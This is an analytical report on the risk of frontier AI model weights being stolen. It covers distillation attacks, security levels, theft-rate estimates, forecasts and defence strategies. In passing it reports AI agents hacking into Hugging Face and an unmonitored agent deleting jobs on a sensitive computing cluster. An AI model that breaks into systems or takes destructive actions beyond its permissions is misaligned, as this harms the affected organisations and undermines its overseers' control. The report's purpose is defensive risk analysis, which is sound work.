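Distillation also requires taking far less data than stealing weights. Anthropic's August report counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and they bring a real improvement in risky skills such as hacking. If each transcript takes up 20 kilobytes, 10,000 of them total 200 megabytes. Brown and colleagues assumed that the weights of a model like GPT-4 take up 3.6 terabytes, which is 18,000 times as much. A limit on outgoing data that would delay a weight thief for years would hardly slow a distiller, whose transcripts look like ordinary customer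 traffic.

Distillation therefore needs its own defences. Anthropic shortens or paraphrases some of the reasoning its models display, so that other models can learn less from it. When its researchers trained models on the altered transcripts, those models benefited clearly less in programming and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic describes these defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone who tries to get around them.

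Some of the Chinese developers that American agencies accused of distillation in September 2026 might try for the weights if distillation stopped working.

### Seventeen developer-years without a known theft

We can count each developer's exposure from the date it first offered the public a leading model without releasing its weights, and stop counting in early December 2026.

| Developer | Clock starts | Years |
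|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June 2020 | 6.5 |
| Anthropic | March 2023 | 3.7 |
| Google | March 2023 | 3.7 |
| xAI | November 2023 | 3.1 |
| Total | | 17.0 |

The table omits Meta, which published the weights of its main models for most of this period and so had little to steal. It also omits Chinese developers with closed models, because outsiders would be even less likely to hear about a theft from one of them.

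The record shows no thefts in 17 developer-years. Even if every theft would have come to light, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/17, or about 18% a year, on the theft rate. If the true rate were 10% a year, there would be an 18% chance of seeing no thefts over this period. If only one theft in five became known, that chance would rise to 71%.

A theft of model weights may well remain unknown. OpenAI disclosed that it didn't know its own agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week afterwards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Professional spies trying to stay hidden for years would probably be harder to detect than those agents.

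Anthropic took much longer to notice a fault in its safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons didn't run on traffic from its human-feedback platforms. During that time, about 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors exchanged some 133 million messages with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have caught. A later review of the surviving transcripts found no worrying misuse. This wasn't a breach, but it shows that a control and its log can fail together for almost a year, even at a company that takes security seriously.

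In another case from the August report, an unmonitored AI agent deleted many jobs from a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff found out because the jobs were missing, but they couldn't detect the copying of a file this way because the original would still be there.

A developer that discovered a theft might not disclose it. A 2023 intrusion at OpenAI stayed private for more than a year. California's frontier AI law, as signed in September 2025, requires developers to report a theft of weights to the state only if it leads to death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could steal a model without the developer having to report it.

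Candour also distorts comparisons between companies, because a developer that publishes less could look safer without being safer. Three of the four entries for 2026 in the table of breaches are Anthropic's, and the eleven-month filter failure is public because Anthropic chose to describe it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds some of the disclosures alarming, but considers the report moderately good news if Anthropic hasn't silently left out the worst.

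Some of the 17 developer-years are more informative than others. OpenAI's first two and a half years came before ChatGPT, when few governments had much interest in stealing a language model, so the absence of a theft in 2021 may mean only that nobody tried. The most recent years are a better guide to the present, but the four developers have fewer than four developer-years in 2026 between them.

Less serious breaches provide slightly more data. The same four developers had five deliberate breaches of this kind: the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, Ding's thefts, the alleged theft at xAI, Hacktron's test and the contractors' use of Mythos Preview. That is 0.29 per developer-year, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.7. Excluding Hacktron's test, which was not intended to steal anything, lowers the rate to 0.24.

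None of the five deliberate breaches ended with stolen weights, but with so few cases, the share that reach the weights could still be as high as 45%. It is probably much lower, because developers guard weights more closely than forums and code, and we don't know that any of the intruders were looking for weights. Multiplying 0.29 by 45% would therefore give an upper extreme rather than a sensible estimate.

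### How well the leading developers guard weights now

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's five-level scale. That would protect against most criminals but not against skilled hackers working for a state. The newspaper attributed the ratings to two people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Reuters couldn't independently verify the report.

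Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, supported the lower reading, telling the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Earlier in 2026, attacksurfaceai made a similar estimate, putting frontier developers in general at roughly SL3.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair objection to a precise rating, since some of SL3's requirements concern how staff handle weights inside the company. But an outside assessor can miss faults as well as protections, so it's unclear whether full access would have raised or lowered the rating.

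The dispute matters less for attacks by states, because Anthropic concedes that its protections aren't meant to stop some of them. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the weight-security appendix in Anthropic's report, the protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They explicitly exclude sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard of protecting against those attackers.

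Anthropic's 2025 safety policy used the term "sophisticated insiders" broadly, for anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. If the August report uses the same definition, the exclusion covers the employees whose risk the clearance records help to estimate. RAND's SL3 is supposed to withstand insiders, so the exclusion would also be consistent with a rating slightly below SL3.

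Anthropic calls its set of protections ASL-3, for "AI Safety Level 3", which is a level on the company's own scale and is different from SL3. When Anthropic introduced these protections in May 2025, it described the security measures as a defence against non-state attackers. The August 2026 report gives them much the same scope. Anthropic's models had improved greatly in between, which gave states more reason to want them.

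The August report lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access, and a rule that machines may run only approved programs. attacksurfaceai points out that the rule on approved programs is an SL4 measure. Anthropic had also partly met another SL4 requirement by limiting outgoing data through its network, though SL4 calls for limits in the hardware. These measures deserve some credit, but a developer reaches SL4 only when it has all the measures that level requires.

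The public version of the report also blacks out caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. The secrecy is understandable, because publishing a list of weaknesses would help attackers, but it means an outside analyst can't give any one control full credit.

The December assessments, as reported, covered only OpenAI and Anthropic. Other developers have published goals or statements about their security, which are weaker evidence than a rating. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended SL2 for models that could seriously help with hacking or weapons of mass destruction, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. In August 2025, xAI stated that its security was sufficient against a motivated thief who wasn't working for a state. Neither document contains an outside test.

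Moving up the scale would be expensive. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Rosen listed measures it would take, including isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can reach. All of these could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do a lot more and that the government should require it. Rosen wanted the government to share classified threat assessments and security experts, which a company can't buy.

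Anthropic expects its model weights to become harder to protect, for reasons that could increase both the number of attempts and their chance of success. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to target. Attackers' AI tools may also improve faster than defences, as they did for Hacktron in a single day. And as developers check customers more carefully and make distillation less useful, stealing the weights becomes more attractive to anyone who wants a model without its safeguards.

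## Estimating the chance of weight theft over one, three and five years

Anthropic's reasons for expecting its weights to become harder to protect suggest a rising risk but don't quantify it. The estimate below is for one leading developer with the defences of December 2026. It adds the yearly hazards of insider, external and accidental breaches. Each hazard starts from a recorded rate, adjusted for unnoticed breaches and for the ways a file differs from other guarded things.

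### The inputs

| Cause | Input | Basis | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Detection fraction, d | Judgement | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Insider | People with access to the weights | Judgement | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Insider | Known offenders per 100,000 person-years | Clearance records (middle value a judgement) | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Insider | Allowance for weaker vetting | Judgement | ×1 | ×2 | ×3 |
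| Insider | Share of offenders who get the weights out | Judgement | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| External | Recorded breaches per year | 24 federal agencies, 2015–2024 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| External | Allowance for a more valuable target | Judgement | ×2 | ×3 | ×4 |
| External | Share of intrusions that end with stolen weights | Judgement | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Accidental | Recorded exposures per developer-year | Developers' own record | 3 in 17 | 3 in 17 | 3 in 17 |
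| Accidental | Share of exposures that involve weights | Judgement | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Accidental | Chance that somebody copies them | Judgement | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The table leaves out laboratories and nuclear sites. Nearly all laboratory breaches are accidents that can't happen to a file, and nuclear sites have no usable rate per person.

The figure of 1,000 people comes from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, which is a scenario of how AI might develop. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading American developer could interact with model weights in their daily research in late 2024. Developers have since restricted access but also hired many more people, so the true number could be well above or below 1,000.

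The lowest offender rate (0.07) is for people with Top Secret clearance, and the highest (0.8) is for the NSA. Three of the five people charged at the NSA had taken large amounts of material. The table uses shares lower than three in five because someone stealing weights also has to get past limits on outgoing data and two-person approval.

For outsiders, the allowance raises the recorded rate from 5% a year to between 10% and 20%. The four leading developers had three external breaches in 17 developer-years, a rate of 18% a year. Excluding Hacktron's authorised test leaves two breaches, or 12% a year. The allowance is therefore about right for intrusions in general. Nobody knows what share of intrusions would end with stolen weights. None of those three did, but even if 20% of intrusions led to theft, there would be about a 50% chance of seeing no thefts in three intrusions.

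### The three hazards added together

In the middle case, 1,000 people at 0.25 per 100,000 give an insider rate of 0.25% a year. Dividing by a detection fraction of 0.5 raises this to 0.5%, and the allowance for vetting doubles it to 1%. If a fifth of those offenders get the weights out, the annual rate of theft by insiders is 0.2%. The other hazards are calculated the same way.

| | Low | Middle | High |
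|---|---|---|---|
| Insider hazard per year | 0.002% | 0.2% | 9.6% |
| External hazard per year | 0.25% | 3.0% | 20% |
| Accidental hazard per year | 0.02% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| **Total hazard per year** | 0.27% | 3.5% | 32% |
| One developer, one year | 0.3% | 3.4% | 27% |
| One developer, three years | 0.8% | 9.9% | 61% |
| One developer, five years | 1.4% | 16% | 80% |
| At least one of five developers, one year | 1.4% | 16% | 80% |
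| At least one of five developers, three years | 4.0% | 41% | 99% |
| At least one of five developers, five years | 6.6% | 58% | Over 99% |

The rows for five developers assume that all five have the same hazard and that thefts are independent. But the developers share suppliers and software, so thefts would tend to cluster, and the chance of at least one would be somewhat lower than the table shows. A thief who wants any frontier model can pick the weakest of the five, which would push the chance up.

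The low case combines all the favourable values and the high case all the unfavourable ones, so both are extreme. The high case would mean that weights had already been stolen from leading developers about six times in 20 developer-years. That is hard to believe, though not impossible if the thieves were careful enough to avoid detection.

Changing one input at a time shows which judgements matter most. The middle case starts from a five-year chance of 16%.

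| Input changed | Lower-risk value | Five-year chance | Higher-risk value | Five-year chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection fraction | 0.8 | 10% | 0.2 | 35% |
| Share of intrusions that end with stolen weights | 2% | 5% | 20% | 28% |
| Allowance for a more valuable target | ×2 | 12% | ×4 | 20% |
| People with access | 200 | 15% | 2,000 | 17% |

The number of people with access hardly matters here, but only because the rate per person in the clearance records is so low. Dean assumed a far higher rate: about 0.5% of the employees with privileged access to a leading American developer's research secrets were leaking to China, rising to 1% in 2026. He based this on the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project.

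If 0.5% of staff are spies at any time, and a spy stays in place for five years on average, then 0.1% of staff become spies each year. That is 100 per 100,000, a hundred times the adjusted rate in the middle case. Assuming again that a fifth of them get the weights out, the five-year chance of theft rises from 16% to 69%.

Dean's figure is probably too high for weights. The Manhattan Project is famous partly because spies got into it. Many of them acted out of wartime sympathy for the Soviet Union, and they passed on ideas rather than terabytes of data. But it is also one of the few cases in which a rival state tried hard to penetrate a project this valuable. Most clearance holders are never targeted that way, so the middle case may well understate the risk from insiders.

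### What the developers' clean record adds

The four leading developers have gone 17 developer-years without a known theft, and an assumed three more for a fifth developer bring the total to 20. From this record, the Jeffreys estimate is 2.5% a year and the rule-of-three upper limit is 15%. Over five years, the chance of theft for one developer is 12% at the estimated rate and 53% at the upper limit.

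If only some thefts would have become public, the record is equivalent to fewer years.

| Share of thefts that would be known | Equivalent developer-years | Mean rate per year | Upper limit per year | Five-year chance at the mean | Five-year chance at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 2.5% | 15% | 12% | 53% |
| Half | 10 | 5% | 30% | 22% | 78% |
| One in five | 4 | 12.5% | 75% | 46% | 98% |

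The last row is very weak evidence, because its 12.5% is the half event added by the prior, divided by four years. Allowing for uncertainty about the rate lowers the row's five-year chance from 46% to 33%. A low share is realistic for spies, since RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intruders remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them.

The record is more useful for choosing among the three cases. An analyst might first give the low, middle and high cases weights of 25%, 50% and 25%, which is another judgement. The weighted five-year chance of theft would then be 28%. Given each case's detection fraction, the chance of no known theft in 20 developer-years is 96% in the low case, 71% in the middle case and 28% in the high case. Updating on the clean record changes the weights to 36%, 53% and 11%.

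| | One year | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 5% | 12% | 17% |
| At least one of five developers | 17% | 34% | 44% |

If every theft were certain to become public, the same update would have cut one developer's five-year chance of weight theft to 9%. The combined estimate is nearly twice that because some thefts might stay secret.

Almost half of the 17% estimate comes from the high case, which has only 11% of the weight. Starting with 40% on the low case and 10% rather than 25% on the high case would lower the estimate to 11%. Giving less weight to the early developer-years, when thieves had less reason to try, would raise it.

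### Comparison with other judgements

RAND's feasibility scores suggest a higher risk than the middle case. The scores run from 1 to 5 in steps of 20 percentage points, where 1 means up to a 20% chance of success and 5 means more than 80%. RAND gave a 5 to 20 of its 38 attack vectors for the most capable attackers, OC5, and to nine for OC4.

These are the chances of completing one step, and a theft usually takes several. An operation that needs three independent steps succeeds 34% of the time if each step scores 4 (about 70%), and 2.7% of the time if each scores 2 (about 30%). One such operation a year against a developer would give a hazard close to the high case's total at the 34% success rate, or close to the middle case's external hazard at the 2.7% rate.

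Most of the scores assume a target with SL1 defences, so the lower figure fits developers at or just below SL3 better. But the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If ten a year targeted one developer, even a 2.7% success rate would give a 24% chance of theft within the year.

Some AI safety researchers call security "state-proof" if a top-priority effort by a state such as China would have an 80% to 90% chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. At a constant hazard, this implies a 23% to 43% chance of theft within five years. That is higher than the combined estimate for a developer today, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the definition assumes a top-priority attack while the combined estimate includes the possibility that nobody makes one. To keep the five-year risk from such an effort down to 10%, a developer would need a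 96% chance of preventing theft for two years.

Dean defined his levels of weight security by a shorter test, a 95% chance of defeating an attempt that lasts under two months. An attacker who made independent two-month attempts back to back would have a 26% chance of succeeding within a year and a 79% chance within five years. A security target is therefore of little use unless it specifies how many attempts the defenses must withstand.

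Published forecasts of theft vary widely. Dean's scenario, written in April 2025, had China stealing the leading American model in early 2027. He also reported a strong consensus among people polled at AI security workshops that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, and took it as a sign that security was far from adequate. People at such workshops may worry about theft more than other specialists do. The combined estimate of 34% for five developers over three years is much lower than that consensus implies.

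Prediction markets cover narrower questions. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of its models ...* put the chance at 41% for the rest of the year. It counted thefts by cyberattack that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic disclosed. Even if these four developers announced every theft they discovered, the middle case would give about 4% over those eight months, and the high case about 10%. One automated trader put the chance at 18%. The market was small and used play money, so its 41% is weak evidence against the lower figures. By early December, none of the four had disclosed such a theft.

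Metaculus, a forecasting site, asked whether it would be confirmed before 2027 that the agents behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had also taken weights from OpenAI. In September, 14 forecasters put the chance at 7%. The chance that the agents took weights could be higher, since a theft may never be confirmed.

An older question shows the risk of reading too much into one good result. In Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), 57 forecasters gave a 1% chance that the weights of Meta's OPT-175B would leak or be hacked by the start of 2023. Those weights didn't leak, but the weights of Meta's next major model, LLaMA, did.

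### How long a stolen model stays useful

A stolen model gives its thief less of an advantage once anyone can download an equally good one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index of general ability to measure how far models with downloadable weights lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

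The 93 days overstate how long a thief would have kept the advantage in this case. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1, came out on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1 first reached the score. Someone who stole Fable 5.1 on its release day would have been ahead of the public only for that time. The figure rose to 93 because another 29 days had passed by December.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index of ability. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government estimate of four to seven months for hacking.

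The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. If so, indexes built on public tests make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

The next table shows how long a thief would stay ahead. It uses 64 days for general ability and 200 days for hacking (near the top of the British range), and assumes that the developer uses a new model internally for 90 days before releasing it.

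| When the thief has the complete file | General ability | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days before release | 154 days | 290 days |
| On release day | 64 days | 200 days |
| 75 days after release | None | 125 days |

A tight limit on outgoing data can therefore make a theft pointless for someone who only wants a good general model. If the 75-day theft calculated earlier began on the day the model was released, an equally good model would be free to download before the thief had finished.

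A late theft still matters if the thief wants to do something that open-weight models can't yet do, such as carry out a particular kind of attack. It also matters if the stolen model can speed up AI research, because a few months' use might produce a lead that lasts after the model is outdated. The gap stays short only while somebody keeps publishing strong weights. If Chinese developers stopped, the useful life of a stolen model would rise towards the American figure of about six months.

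"Late" here means late in the life of one model, not late in the five-year period. A developer keeps replacing its best model, so a thief who gets in during the fifth year takes that year's model. The 17% chance of theft over five years therefore still matters, even though today's models will be obsolete by then.

### Adapting attackers, AI and unlike cases

One objection to projecting past rates forward is that attackers adapt. They already choose among several routes to the same end. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that six Chinese companies were accused of distilling models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the four developers whose clean record went into the update. That record may partly reflect attackers having an easier alternative, rather than good defences. If distillation became harder, attempts to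 steal the weights could rise quickly.

The calculation can include adaptation, which changes the hazard over time. If the middle case's annual hazard of 3.5% grows by half each year, the five-year chance of theft rises from 16% to 37%. If better defences instead cut the hazard by a third each year, the five-year chance falls from 16% to 9%. These changes barely affect the one-year figure, so it is the most dependable of the three and the five-year figure is the least.

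AI could raise or lower the hazard. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report in which an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release. Attackers may therefore not need a frontier model or much money to exploit flaws that somebody has already found. A developer can reduce this danger on its own servers by installing fixes immediately, but the developer still depends on outside suppliers and employees' devices.

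Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, and they can inspect their own code and logs, which most attackers can't. But software can't speed up some defences much. Dean estimated that moving from SL3 to SL5 protection for weights would take about 12 months even as a top-priority government effort, while attackers can adopt a better model on the day it comes out, as Hacktron did. For the next year or two, AI seems more likely to raise the hazard than to lower it, although nobody has measured the net effect.

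The last objection is that spies, federal agencies and AI companies are too different for rates from one to apply to another. Comparing the estimate with records that weren't used to produce it partly answers this. Over five years, the chance of compromise is 7.5% at the Cold War satellites' rate and 36% at the rate from the list of 13 prized secrets. The AI companies' record alone gives between 11% and 33% after allowing for uncertainty about the rate, depending on how many thefts would become known. The combined estimate of 17% is within both ranges.

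This agreement shows that the answer doesn't depend on one questionable comparison, but it isn't independent confirmation, because these figures could have influenced anyone choosing the inputs. A developer who rejects every comparison still has to decide how much to spend on security, and any decision implies some view of the risk.

### Preventing theft or preparing for it

Specialists disagree about how to respond to a risk of this size. Some would invest heavily in SL5, while others assume a state will eventually steal the weights and would prepare for the consequences.

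The case for prevention starts with how much developers' security could improve. Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that participants in its discussions of AI and cyber risk thought many developers' security was still closer to that of a university or a start-up. The FAR.AI talk *Security* argues that the greatest harm from theft is losing the safeguards and the control over who uses the model, rather than the intellectual property. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Palisade's director considers the problem quite solvable because solving it requires no new fundamental science.

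The long preparation time is a reason to begin early. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that may eventually need the highest protection to plan now for buildings, staff vetting and supply chains, even if full use is years away. Their advice is about protecting research ideas, but these preparations take just as long for weights.

We assume, as a judgement, that SL5 cuts the hazard in the middle case to a fifth. A developer that reaches SL5 after one year then lowers its five-year chance of theft from 16% to 6%. If it takes three years, the chance is 11%.

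Sceptics doubt that any file in regular use can be protected for two years against a state that makes stealing it a top priority. They also expect companies to refuse the measures that might work, such as complete isolation, because these would make it nearly impossible to run the business. A company might then adopt a weaker substitute and describe it as equivalent. Sceptics think money is better spent on limiting the harm a stolen model can do, for example by repairing vulnerable software, strengthening defences against disease and planning how to respond once a theft is discovered.

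Closed models' short lead over open-weight models strengthens this argument. If everyone will have a similar model within months, society has to prepare for its abilities whether or not anybody steals the weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that when closed models lead by about six months, developers have time to warn others of a danger and plan for it.

That argument also shows why prevention still matters. If a thief has a dangerous model on its release day, defenders lose the months they would have had to study it first. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much defenders would achieve in that time. Six months is enough to fix many software flaws, but probably not to develop and distribute a new vaccine.

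The balance also depends on who is deciding. If one of five developers reaches SL5 after a year and the other four stay as they are, the middle-case chance that at least one of them loses its weights within five years falls only from 58% to 53%. If all five reach SL5 after a year, it falls to 27%. A single developer can protect its own model by investing in SL5, but a government that wants no frontier model stolen has to bring every developer up to SL5. Even then, it would have about a one in four chance of needing a plan for a theft in the middle case.
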